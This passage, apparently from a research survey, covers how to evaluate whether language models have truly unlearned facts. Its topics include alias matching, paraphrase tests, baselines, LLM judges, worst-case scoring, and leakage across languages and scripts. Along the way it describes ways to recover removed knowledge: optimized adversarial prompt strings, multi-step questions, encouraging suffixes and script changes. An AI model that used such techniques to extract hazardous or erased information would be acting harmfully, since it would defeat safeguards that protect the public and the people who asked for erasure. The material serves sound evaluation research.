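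A total of 12.6 bits multiplies the odds of a match by about 6,270. Whether that is enough depends on the prior odds. If Robert is somewhere in a village register of about 1,000 people, the prior odds for any one record are about 1 to 1,000. The evidence raises them to about 6.3 to 1, so the match is about 86% likely. In a register of a million people, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, and the same evidence makes the match only about 0.6% likely. Many other people in a register that large will share Robert's surname and birth year.

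If the software used a nickname dictionary to count "Bob" as agreeing with "Robert", and the same m and u applied, the given name would add 6.32 bits instead of subtracting 2.31. The match would then be about 71% likely even in the register of a million.

Fellegi and Sunter also show that agreement on a rarer name deserves more weight, since two different people are less likely to share it. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes how researchers account for partial agreement by dividing string similarity into several levels. "Stephen" and "Steven" could then count as a near match, with its own pair of probabilities.

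The method links pairs whose total is above an upper threshold, rejects pairs whose total is below a lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to examine. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given rates of wrong links and wrong rejections, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. Binette and Steorts warn that real data often break this assumption. For example, relatives tend to share both a surname and an address, so counting the two as separate evidence would overstate the chance that a father and son are the same person.

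The method works very well when the fields are reliable. Dasanaike linked the records of North Carolina voters who had moved, using only names and birth years, and Splink and fastLink both had F1 scores of about 97%. In a separate simulation that replaced given names with nicknames, both did slightly better than EnsembleLink, presumably because the surname and birth year still matched.

### Namesakes and context

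Different people can also share a name, which is the opposite problem to aliases. Binette and Steorts cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of medical research, that found 15,980 publications by authors listed as "J. Lee". More than two thirds of authors in the database shared a name with at least one other. Comparing the names more closely can't separate these people, because the names are identical.

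Context such as dates, relatives, jobs and places can help match different names to one person or thing. Entity linking, a related task, uses the surrounding text to decide which database entry a name refers to. In Dasanaike's tests on place names in six languages, adding the country and region raised EnsembleLink's F1 score from 70.1% to 95.1%.

Chen and Zhang's set of historical names includes two people who both appear as "Oghul Qaimish". The researchers tested five language models on five pairs of people with identical names. Given only the names, the models failed to tell the people apart in all 25 attempts. When each name came with a short description based on historical sources, they succeeded in 24 attempts and abstained in the other. Five pairs are a small sample. Chen and Zhang also chose them from cases with good sources for both people, so descriptions may help less with obscure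 people.

A name can also distract a model from useful context. On a larger set of 108 pairs, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, was right 94.4% of the time when it saw only the descriptions and 88.0% when it saw the names too. The difference could be due to chance, but all 13 errors made with the names visible treated two different people as one, and the model had kept ten of those pairs apart when it saw only the descriptions.

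### Synonyms and broader terms

Technical terms raise some of the same problems. "Aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" are two names for one substance, but their spellings and sounds have little in common, so the methods for catching misspellings would not match them. A table of synonyms, or a model that has learned that the two names mean the same thing, would match them.

"Painkiller" is a broader term than "aspirin" because it also covers ibuprofen and paracetamol. A language model may well give the two words similar vectors, since they appear in similar texts. Closeness in meaning is therefore not enough to show that two terms name the same thing. It is more useful to check whether every true statement about one is also true of the other. This holds for aspirin and acetylsalicylic acid, but not for aspirin and painkillers in general.

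Standard identifiers can often settle whether two names refer to the same thing. The Chemical Abstracts Service gives aspirin the registry number 50-78-2, whichever name is used. A chemical formula is less reliable because different substances can share one, just as different people can share a name. Aspirin and caffeic acid, for example, both have the formula C9H8O4.

### How a wrong match spoils an unlearning test

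Suppose developers want a model to forget Robert Ashdown, but their list of his aliases wrongly includes Roberta Ashdown. If the model correctly answers a question about Roberta, the test will count this as leakage. If the model never knew anything about her, its failure to answer may look like successful forgetting, unless the researchers have checked what the original model could answer. If her name is also in the forget set, training may remove knowledge about her that the model should have kept. Treating a broader term as an alias causes similar problems, since a model that has forgotten aspirin should still answer questions about painkillers.

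Missed matches can also distort the scoring. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, used software to search the models' answers for known names. The software could not recognise any name that began with a capital letter outside the basic Latin alphabet, such as the Polish "Ł". In an unlearning test, the same fault would make a model seem to have forgotten people it still named correctly.

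## How to build and score a check

Matching methods can supply other names for a target, but an evaluator must also decide which facts to ask about, how to word the questions and what counts as a correct answer. Researchers have published methods for each step.

### Choosing the facts and writing the questions

The evaluator first chooses which facts the model should lose. In *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?*, Dahal and Xiong write each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as "Einstein", "won" and "Nobel Prize". They propose asking the model for the fact directly, in a paraphrase, and through a question that takes several steps of reasoning. They also propose checking that the model still knows that Einstein was a physicist.

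A test written without a list of facts can miss most of what the model learned. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used software to extract facts from the news articles and Harry Potter books on which the MUSE test set is built. MUSE's 100 test questions covered 0.8% of the facts in the articles and 7.1% of those in the books.

About a third of the facts in the forget set also appeared in the retain set, so unlearning did not need to remove them. Counting them as failures raised one average score for remaining knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%. Jiang and colleagues' software excludes a shared fact only if the names and relation extracted from both sets match exactly. It would probably miss a fact that appears under "Robert Ashdown" in one set and "Bob Ashdown" in the other.

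The evaluator then collects aliases and verifies them by hand, as Gopal and colleagues did with names from Wikidata. Descriptions also need to be checked by hand, as Maharjan and Liu (2026) did in *ShadowBench* to make sure that each one fits only one person. In a sample of ten people's Wikipedia pages, only 2.1% of the sentences passed their filters and this manual check.

Test paraphrases should come from a different language model than the training questions. Otherwise, the unlearned model may pass because it has learned to react to one language model's style. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini for training paraphrases and three other models for test paraphrases, with five per question from each. The separation was incomplete because one of the three, Phi-3.5-mini, belongs to the same family as Phi-4-mini. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*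 (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used models from two different companies for its test set, SUITE.

A paraphrase must ask for the same fact as the original question. The instructions in *SAUL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, require a paraphrase to keep the exact meaning, the answer and the type of question, such as "who" or "when". The paraphrase may not add or remove information, copy more than three words in a row from the original, or replace a concept such as a profession with a related one.

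Control questions show whether the model has lost more than the target facts. Peleg and colleagues use controls on related subjects and general knowledge, and some that share only the form or the words of a forget question. For example, one control for the Challenger space shuttle disaster is a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench. A check on aliases also includes questions about other people that have the same answer as a forget question.

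For hazardous subjects, evaluators use proxy questions, such as those in WMDP, and restrict access to the reworded variants.

### Why each alias needs its own baseline

The evaluator first asks the original model every question in each wording and keeps only the versions it answers correctly. For example, a fictional harbour master, Robert Ashdown, might also appear in the training data as "Bob Ashdown" and occasionally as "the Commodore". The evaluator would ask the same 20 questions under each name, before and after unlearning.

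| Name in the question | Correct before | Of these, still correct after | Share of all 20 | Share of those correct before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Ashdown | 18 | 2 | 10% | 11% |
| Bob Ashdown | 15 | 9 | 45% | 60% |
| The Commodore | 3 | 2 | 10% | 67% |

The original model could answer only three of the 20 questions when they called Ashdown "the Commodore", and the unlearned model still answers two of those three. The other 17 can't measure forgetting under the nickname, because the model couldn't answer them that way even before unlearning. Counting all 20 makes the model seem to have forgotten Ashdown equally well under both names. However, three questions are too few to measure how well the forgetting carried over.

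The original model may fail a question that uses a nickname because it doesn't know the fact or because it doesn't know whom the nickname refers to. To find out which, the evaluator can ask the same question with the usual name, as Maharjan and Liu do for questions that describe a person instead of naming them.

Baselines also differ between kinds of question. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters revealed, before unlearning, an average of 74% of the facts about four subjects when questions asked for the fact, and 91% when questions supplied the fact and asked for the subject. The same score after unlearning would therefore be a larger drop on the second kind of question.

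### Scoring the answers

Many unlearning tests score answers by word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct answer, even if other words come in between. Its recall version divides the length of this series by the length of the correct answer. Singh and colleagues show how this score can mislead, using the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" as an example.

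| Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | Yes |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | Yes |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | No |

In an unlearning test, the wrong answer would look most like leakage.

Singh and colleagues therefore used a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. It receives the question, the correct answer and the unlearned model's reply, and returns yes or no for whether the reply leaks the answer. A reply that begins with a refusal but still gives the name or date counts as leakage. When six people assessed 360 answers, the judge's verdicts matched theirs closely, while ROUGE-L scores matched poorly. Replacing the judge model or rewording its instructions changed the final scores by at most one percentage point. These tests used short factual answers, so they don't show how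 well a judge recognises obscure aliases.

A simpler method is to compare each reply with a list of accepted names, as *AgentDoxx* does with its dictionary of nicknames. If the correct answer is "Pelé", the list should also contain "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". The results are easy to reproduce, but the method misses any alias not on the list and may count "It was not Pelé" as correct.

Jiang and colleagues test for remaining knowledge in two ways. One requires every word of the correct answer to appear in the reply. The other uses a model trained to recognise when one statement follows from another, so it can accept a correct answer worded differently.

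The probability a model gives the correct answer can reveal knowledge that a refusal hides, as it did in Ma and colleagues' tests of refusal training. But the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, and the result depends on how the answer is written. A model may give "1947" a low probability just because it tends to write "September 1947". Partly for this reason, Singh and colleagues left out a related test that uses probabilities to infer whether a text was in the training data.

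Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but an evaluator can read off the model's choice in more than one way. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, define two:

letter = the ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(ℓ | p)

text = the a in {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄} with the highest (1/|a|) · log P(a | q)

q is the question alone, and p is the question with its four lettered options. P is the probability the model assigns, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by |a| keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

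The scoring method can change the conclusion about whether unlearning held. Feng and colleagues tested an unlearned model on WMDP's biology questions, adding a string of text designed to recover the lost answers. The model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when it wrote its answers.

Fan and colleagues argue that multiple choice can also make unlearning look more successful than it is, because it doesn't show what the model writes when it answers freely. They recommend adding open-ended questions.

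### Worst-case scores

A single question gives a model only one chance to reveal a fact. A worst-case score counts a fact as forgotten only if no tested wording reveals it. For N facts and k wordings of each, Singh and colleagues define it as:

W(k) = (1/N) · Σ_i max_{j ≤ k} I(i, j)

I(i, j) is 1 if the model correctly answers wording j of the question about fact i, and 0 otherwise. For each fact, the maximum over wordings is therefore 1 if the model answers any of them correctly. Adding wordings can raise W(k) but never lower it, so scores based on different numbers of wordings are not directly comparable.

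Singh and colleagues applied this score to a model that had undergone unlearning for ten famous people from RWKU. They wrote nine paraphrases of each question. They asked each paraphrase on its own and again after three questions from the retain set with their answers, which encourage the model to reply. These are their results for direct questions, where lower scores indicate more forgetting:

| Unlearning method | ROUGE, original wording | Judge, original wording | Judge, worst case |
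|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 40.5% | 68.7% |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0% | 22.1% |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4% | 50.4% |

ROUGE measures average overlap and the judge counts correct answers, so the first two columns of scores are only roughly comparable. Still, for all four methods, replacing ROUGE with the judge changed the score less than adding wordings did. These averages alone can't show which scoring method is right, so the strongest evidence for the judge is its agreement with people.

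The original model's score also rose, from 61.1% to 78.6%. Part of the increase after unlearning may therefore come from giving the model more chances to state facts it never recalled reliably. A fair comparison uses the original model's worst-case score on the same wordings.

Singh and colleagues found larger increases on their own set of 100 questions about five historical events, with 15 paraphrases of each question. Worst-case scoring raised the original model's score by 31 percentage points, to 76%, and raised the score after unlearning with RMU by 43 points. In another experiment on the same facts, adding fill-in-the-blank questions and hints raised the worst-case score by at most one point for any method.

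Even a low leak rate can produce a high worst-case score. Suppose that each wording has a 4% chance of revealing a fact and that the wordings are independent. The chance that at least one of 15 reveals it is:

1 − 0.96^15 ≈ 46%

In practice, leaks under different wordings are unlikely to be independent, because the questions are all about the same fact. At the other extreme, if the same 4% of facts leaked under every wording, the worst-case score would remain 4%.

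Mistakes by the judge accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly reports leakage in 1% of answers, and its mistakes are independent, the share of fully forgotten facts that it wrongly flags over 15 wordings is:

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14%

With 30 answers per fact, the share would be about 26%. The judge that Singh and colleagues used seems to have done better, at least on refusals. Their unlearning method, JensUn, had a worst-case score of 0% on the 100 historical facts, so the judge raised no false alarms in about 3,000 answers, where an error rate of 1% would have produced about 30. But JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea", which is easy to judge.

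Guessing is a bigger problem, because a model that guesses independently on 15 versions of a four-option question has about a 99% chance of being right at least once. Worst-case scoring therefore suits questions with specific answers, such as names and dates. For this reason, Singh and colleagues avoid yes-or-no questions, which TOFU includes.

They use worst-case scores for the forget set because a person who asks for erasure wants the information to be unrecoverable. They report averages for the retain set. An average over the forget set is also useful because it estimates how often a user who asks once will get the fact.

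A worst-case score across all wordings doesn't show which wording caused the leak, so an evaluator should also report separate scores for nicknames, spellings, languages, paraphrases and descriptions, each beside the original model's score. Peleg and colleagues already separate several types of question. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, groups its tests by the route to the knowledge, such as from a name or face to a fact, or from a fact to the person. Feng and colleagues recommend a similar breakdown by answer format.

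### How many people a test needs

A test that finds no leaks doesn't establish that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no leaks in n cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence bound on the rate:

r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 5% for 60 independent cases and about 28% for nine people, so the nine-person result would still be compatible with leakage for more than a quarter of similar people.

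Asking more questions about the same nine people helps less than it may seem, because answers about one person tend to succeed or fail together. A model may answer many questions under a nickname or fail nearly all of them, depending on whether it connects the nickname with the person. Unlearning may also have worked better for some people than for others.

Suppose that an evaluator asks 20 questions about each of nine people and finds no leaks. Treating all 180 questions as independent would give a bound of 1.7%. A standard correction estimates the equivalent number of independent questions:

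n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of questions, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same person. With ρ = 0.5, the 180 questions count as about 17 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 16%. If no question produces a leak, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count people rather than questions, which gives a bound of 28%.

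The same caution applies to JensUn's score of 0% on 100 historical facts, because the facts concern only five events. With five independent cases, the bound is about 45%.

### Tests that supply the answer

A model may answer correctly because the test supplies the information. For example, Dahal and Xiong suggest a multi-step question about Einstein's prize: "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" A model that had forgotten the prize could still answer "Einstein" because the question mentions relativity.

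Some tests train the unlearned model a little further to see whether the forgotten facts return. Feng and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark, so it could not have known TOFU's 200 invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, trained the model on up to 500 of them and tested it on questions about different authors. Its accuracy improved significantly, probably because it had learned patterns that the questions shared. In an unlearning test, the same improvement could be mistaken for the return of forgotten knowledge.

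Prompts can also encode answers. One attack on unlearned models searches automatically for a 100-token string that makes correct answers more likely when placed before a question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold 100 · log2(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits of information. In earlier research, the attack answered almost 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding that many correct answers would take about 1,300 · log2(4) · 0.55 = 1,430 bits, which is less than the string can hold.

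This calculation shows only that the string could hold the answers, so they also ran an experiment. They trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test questions, then used that copy to search for a string. Adding the string to questions for the ordinary version of the model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary version had not undergone unlearning, so the improvement could not have come from reversing it.

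A nickname or a plain paraphrase carries far less information than a string found by such a search, but hints and detailed descriptions can give away part of the answer. For a question about the Krakatoa eruption, Singh and colleagues tested the hint "Per", the first letters of their expected answer, the volcano Perboewatan. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same prompt to a model that never learned the fact. This is possible with TOFU's invented authors, but rarely with famous people, because most language models have been trained on facts about them.

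Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. They also suggest using the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = |y| / |x*|

Here y is a text, x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce y exactly, and the bars mean length in tokens. A ratio above 1 means the output is longer than the prompt, which is evidence that the model has memorised the text. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without memorising a particular passage. Earlier research cited by Feng and colleagues found that the ratio for Harry Potter material did not change after unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's method.

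## Nicknames, spellings and other languages

Two published studies measure how well forgetting holds when a question uses an alias. Liu and colleagues used aliases for the person the model should forget, while Shah and colleagues used them for other people and things that connect the question to the answer. Both found that aliases made little difference, but each tested fewer than ten people.

### Nine people under another name

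Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest aliases for the 100 people in WPU and checked the suggestions by hand. They found aliases for nine people, such as the Uruguayan president José Batlle y Ordóñez, who also went by Pepe Batlle. They then replaced the full names with the aliases in the test questions and put those questions to models that had already undergone unlearning.

Their forgetting score combines two measures:

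E = 100 · 2(1 − r)g / ((1 − r) + g)

Here r is the average word overlap with the correct answers (ROUGE-L recall), and g is GPT-4's rating of how well the replies avoid revealing the answer, rescaled to 0 to 1. A higher score means more forgetting, and a poor result on either measure lowers it.

| Unlearning method | Full name | Alias | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 90.13 | 89.72 | −0.41 |
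| NPO | 77.29 | 77.63 | +0.34 |
| Distilled refusals | 85.63 | 82.83 | −2.80 |
| Deliberate imagination | 85.67 | 85.28 | −0.39 |
| Name replacement, original method | 72.16 | 86.19 | +14.03 |
| Name replacement, revised, one name | 85.95 | 89.06 | +3.11 |
| Name replacement, revised, 20 names | 84.13 | 88.90 | +4.77 |

For distilled refusals, the researchers instruct the model to act as if it had never heard of the person, then train it to reply that way without the instruction. Deliberate imagination trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of each correct next token. The high scores for gradient ascent mean little, because the model trained with it mostly produced gibberish.

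Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust to a change of name. If the forgetting depended on the full name, scores should fall when the alias is used, but the largest fall is 2.8 points. WPU has about 4.8 questions per person, so nine people would have roughly 43 questions. One changed answer could then move a score by about two points, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

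A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues do not report whether Llama 2 could answer questions that used the aliases before unlearning. WPU includes only questions that the model could answer beforehand, but those questions used the full name. If Llama 2 was already worse at answering questions about "Pepe Batlle" than about "José Batlle y Ordóñez", every score in the alias column would be too high. That could explain why the original name-replacement method scored 14 points better under a name that it did not target.

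It could also hide a failure. If the original model recalled only half as much under the aliases as under the original name, NPO's almost equal scores would mean that it left about twice as large a share of the knowledge in place under the aliases.

The aliases may also have made the test easy. Some appeared occasionally in the Wikipedia pages used as training documents, so the training may have affected them directly, and "Pepe Batlle" keeps part of the surname. The result is therefore better evidence about familiar variants of a name than about a pen name such as "Richard Bachman", which shares no word with "Stephen King" and which a model can connect to him only if it has learned the link.

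### A graph of what the model knew

Shah and colleagues generate their questions from the model's own knowledge. Before unlearning, they ask the model about a person and convert its replies into short facts, such as (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining). They then ask about each new item, such as *The Shining*, and add the resulting facts to a graph. The model rates how relevant each fact is to the person so that they can drop general items such as "books".

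The graph would grow very quickly without a limit, so each round adds only a fraction α as many items as the round before. After d rounds, the number of items is:

N = b · (1 − α^d) / (1 − α)

Here b is the number of items from the first round. For the famous people in RWKU, with α = 0.8, the graphs averaged 57.6 items after one round, 103.7 after two and 140.5 after three. Building each graph took between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model.

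One item can enter the graph under several names, so the software prompts the model to check whether, for example, "Stephen King" is the same as "Stephen Edwin King". It merges the two if the model confirms this with high confidence. This step depends on the model's judgement, which was poor in the tests by Gopal and colleagues.

Each path through the graph becomes a question. "Who wrote The Shining?" takes one step. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two, because the model must first identify the book. "Who married the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes three. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 questions of each length. For a further test, they replaced the intermediate people or things in the two-step questions with aliases.

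The researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the methods, so lower figures mean more forgetting.

| Method | One step | Two steps | Two steps with aliases | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 14.7 | 19.2 | 22.8 | 28.5 |
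| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 31.2 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 30.7 |
| Logit difference | 11.2 | 18.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 20.1 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 33.9 |

The logit-difference method trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its scores from those of the main model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, then changes the original model's parameters in the opposite direction.

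Aliases raised the average score from 27.0% to 29.4%, with increases of 1.2 to 5.2 points across all 12 methods. The original model did about equally well with and without aliases, so the renamed questions were not simply easier. But with 100 questions, 2.4 points is only two or three answers, and the test was similar for every method, so a few unusual questions could have shifted all 12 results together.

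This test uses another name for something that leads to the answer, such as a character or a book, but not for King, whom the model still has to name. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues describe alias questions as ones that accept "Stephen Edwin King" as an answer in place of "Stephen King", which doesn't rename him in the question either. One of their sample one-step questions does refer to him by a nickname, the King of Horror, but they report no separate score for such questions.

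Adding steps had a larger effect. Average recovery rose from 20.1% with one step to 33.9% with three, while the original model's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 84.1%. Recovery therefore doubled from about 20% to about 40% of what the original model could answer. Shah and colleagues found similar increases in two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2, and in tests on TOFU's invented authors.

The increase is more striking because unlearning also damaged facts that the longer questions rely on. Accuracy on facts one step away from the target, such as the name of the protagonist of *The Shining*, fell from 98.9% to an average of 61.7%. Asking the models to work through two-step questions one step at a time made almost no difference; the average was 26.9%.

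In a separate case study on the Harry Potter books, the model still answered 9.2% of one-step questions and 26.4% of three-step questions after unlearning by gradient ascent, even though scores of zero on MUSE's existing measures of remaining knowledge suggested complete removal. Shah and colleagues had to adapt their procedure for this study because the model was supposed to retain information from fan pages about the same characters.

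The sample of people is again small. Each run removed two people (1% of RWKU's 200 targets) and the results average three runs, so the main figures cover at most six famous people, however many questions the graph supplied about each.

### Why extra steps may matter more than extra names

Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the original model using PatchScopes, a technique for translating a model's internal vectors into words. They ran a question through the model and copied the vector at the final position after each layer. They then inserted each vector into a second prompt, which used examples such as "cat is cat" to get the model to repeat whatever it was given. The word the model produced showed which person or thing the vector represented.

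With a one-step question about who wrote *The Shining*, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. With the two-step question about Jack Torrance, "The Shining" appeared first, in layers 1 to 11, followed by "Stephen King" in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model almost completely failed to reach King from the one-step question, but with the two-step question the book still appeared in the early layers and King in the later ones.

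This suggests that unlearning mainly disrupts the layers that retrieve King for a direct question, and that a longer question can avoid the damage by retrieving him in later layers. This is still a hypothesis, because Shah and colleagues did not test it by switching off particular layers. Their analysis, which they describe as qualitative, follows one example, which they chose because unlearning had worked for the short question and failed for the long one.

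If the hypothesis is right, it helps reconcile the two studies. The questions in WPU are direct, and an alias changes only how they begin. Sakata and colleagues found that different names for one subject have similar vectors by a model's early layers. The model could therefore process an alias in the same middle layers as the full name, where unlearning has taken effect. A two-step question would reach the target by another path through the model. Aliases would then have a small effect and extra steps a larger one. Shah and colleagues did not test this by tracing an alias through the layers.

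Even without this explanation, the two studies would be compatible, because a model could pass the WPU test and fail Shah and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues found that, for most methods, a model did not reveal more when the target had another name. Shah and colleagues found that extra steps reveal more, and that renaming an intermediate item adds a little to this.

### RWKU's synonym questions

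RWKU also contains questions with aliases and is much larger than either of these tests. Jin and colleagues wrote 6,984 questions of nine adversarial kinds, including one they call synonym manipulation. They kept only questions that Llama 3 could answer before unlearning, so each wording has its own baseline, unlike the aliases in WPU.

However, their definition of a synonym is broad. It covers aliases for people and abbreviations for places, and the replaced term may refer to the target or to anything else in the question. One of their examples asks which pen name "the mastermind behind 'The Stand'" used, which describes Stephen King rather than giving another name for him. A score for this category therefore combines results for aliases, descriptions, and changes that leave the target's name as it was.

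For the nine kinds together, the average overlap with the correct answers after gradient ascent was 46.7, compared with 31.6 on plain questions. After NPO, the scores were 24.8 and 21.0. The original model scored 77.7 and 76.4, so the adversarial questions were barely easier for it. Jin and colleagues single out four kinds as effective at recovering knowledge:

- commands placed before the question
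- encouraging phrases placed after it
- multiple choice
- questions that give facts about the target and ask for the name

Synonyms and other languages are not on this list. Their absence is consistent with the small effect of aliases in WPU, but it doesn't show that aliases had no effect.

### Questions in other languages

Liu and colleagues also translated their questions into Spanish and French and tested them on models that had each unlearned two people. Most scores changed little. NPO, for example, scored 79.93 in English, 81.25 in Spanish and 79.48 in French. Excluding gradient ascent, the largest falls were for deliberate imagination in Spanish, from 83.38 to 77.91, and for the original name-replacement method in French, from 75.89 to 70.36.

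Other changes to the prompt lowered scores far more. A model given only an instruction to forget scored 82.94 in English, 90.11 in Spanish and 84.93 in French. Its score fell to 5.00 when up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people came before the question.

The high scores in Spanish and French may partly reflect the model's weak skills in those languages. These experiments used Llama 2, which Lizzo and Heck (2026) class as English-only in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*.

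*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) also reports little leakage under translation. Of 1,116 replies from models unlearned with four methods, 33 (about 3%) overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as leaks. Most of the risk was in German and Spanish, and there were no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Adversarial prompts in English succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, but the paper measured their success differently from leakage under translation.

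The result for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese needs some caution. The test counted leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, so it misses a correct answer in Arabic script if the reference is in Latin letters. A model that knew a fact less well in Hindi before unlearning would also leak less in Hindi.

A much larger study found that forgetting carries over unevenly. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught facts to three families of models, using 27 languages in turn. They then unlearned the facts in the language of teaching and tested the models in up to 174 combinations of language and script. Their measure of remaining knowledge is:

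R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_T − p_O)

Each p is an average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length. U is the unlearned model, T is the model that learned the facts, and O is a model trained only on the retain set, so it never learned them. R is 0 if U matches O and 1 if unlearning had no effect. The removal rate is 1 − R.

Skow and colleagues stopped each training run once it had removed about 95% of the knowledge in the training language. This makes the methods easier to compare, because none could look better just by training longer.

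| Method | Removal in the training language | Removal with only the question in another language | Removal with question and answer in another language | Knowledge left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

Forgetting carried over well when the question changed language but the answer did not. It carried over less well with SimNPO and RMU when both changed. After RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal. Gradient difference did better, but a rate above 100% is a sign of over-forgetting, because it means the correct answer became less likely than in a model that had never seen it. Most of the languages with the worst results had little training data, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently among them.

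These findings do not necessarily conflict with the 3% leak rate in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, because a correct answer can remain far more probable than it should be even when the model writes something else.

How models use several languages may explain why changing the answer matters more. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked questions in one language and told the model to reply in the language it had learned the facts in. Performance improved greatly, which suggests that a question in either language can reach the same internal knowledge even when the model can't express the answer in both. Unlearning in one language can disrupt this shared knowledge and so cause forgetting in another.

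Skow and colleagues found the same difference during learning. Teaching a model a fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average when the question and answer were in the language used for teaching. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when the answer was too.

Lizzo and Heck are more pessimistic. They translated TOFU into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, unlearned the invented authors in one language and tested in the others. Their own method, UNLEARN, identifies the directions in the model's parameters that encode the forget set and removes them. It was the only method to pass TOFU's statistical test of forgetting in any pair of languages without severely damaging the model. Forgetting usually carried over better from English to another language than the other way round, and results were worse for Chinese and Hindi.

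But most of the methods in this study also failed the test when both training and testing were in English, so their failure in Spanish doesn't show that forgetting was limited to English. UNLEARN's results are more useful because that method did work in English.

A system that blocks answers without changing the model has to recognise the target in every language. *ICCU* (2026) tests one that puts refusal rules in the prompt, using TOFU questions translated into six languages. With these rules, the model still refused most questions about the forgotten authors in Spanish, Italian and Chinese, while a separate classifier that screened questions became much less reliable in Italian and Chinese. In Chinese, however, the rules also blocked more questions about authors the model should have remembered. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) applies translation tests to hazardous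 subjects, using WMDP questions in Spanish and Russian.

### Other scripts and misspelled names

A change of script can undo forgetting even when the language stays the same. Skow and colleagues trained models to forget facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. One question was about the genre in which Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, mainly writes. Training lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. Training on Devanagari questions likewise had a weak effect on questions in Latin letters.

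This is strong evidence that forgetting can depend on the written form, because the words, their order and the expected answer were the same in both scripts, and the original model knew the fact in both. The figures come from a single example, but Skow and colleagues report weak removal across scripts more generally.

Lizzo and Heck also tested Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Unlearning in English affected Latin-letter Hindi more than Devanagari Hindi. Unlearning in Latin-letter Hindi also affected Devanagari Hindi more than unlearning in English did. The pattern for Chinese was similar. So sharing either a script or a language with the training questions seems to help unlearning carry over, though a gap remains between the two scripts.

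Lizzo and Heck's finding is compatible with the weak transfer in the Kalkidan Abera example because they compare source languages with each other. Latin-letter Hindi can be a better source than English and still leave much of the knowledge in place. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the same general pattern in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. Forgetting often carried over between closely related languages but could weaken substantially across languages and scripts, and the effect depended on the direction of transfer. Lizzo and Heck used the same three models, so this result is less independent than a test on new models would be.

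All these experiments change the script of the whole question. None transliterates only the name, for example by putting "Стивен Кинг" into an otherwise English question, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the name and how much from the words around it.

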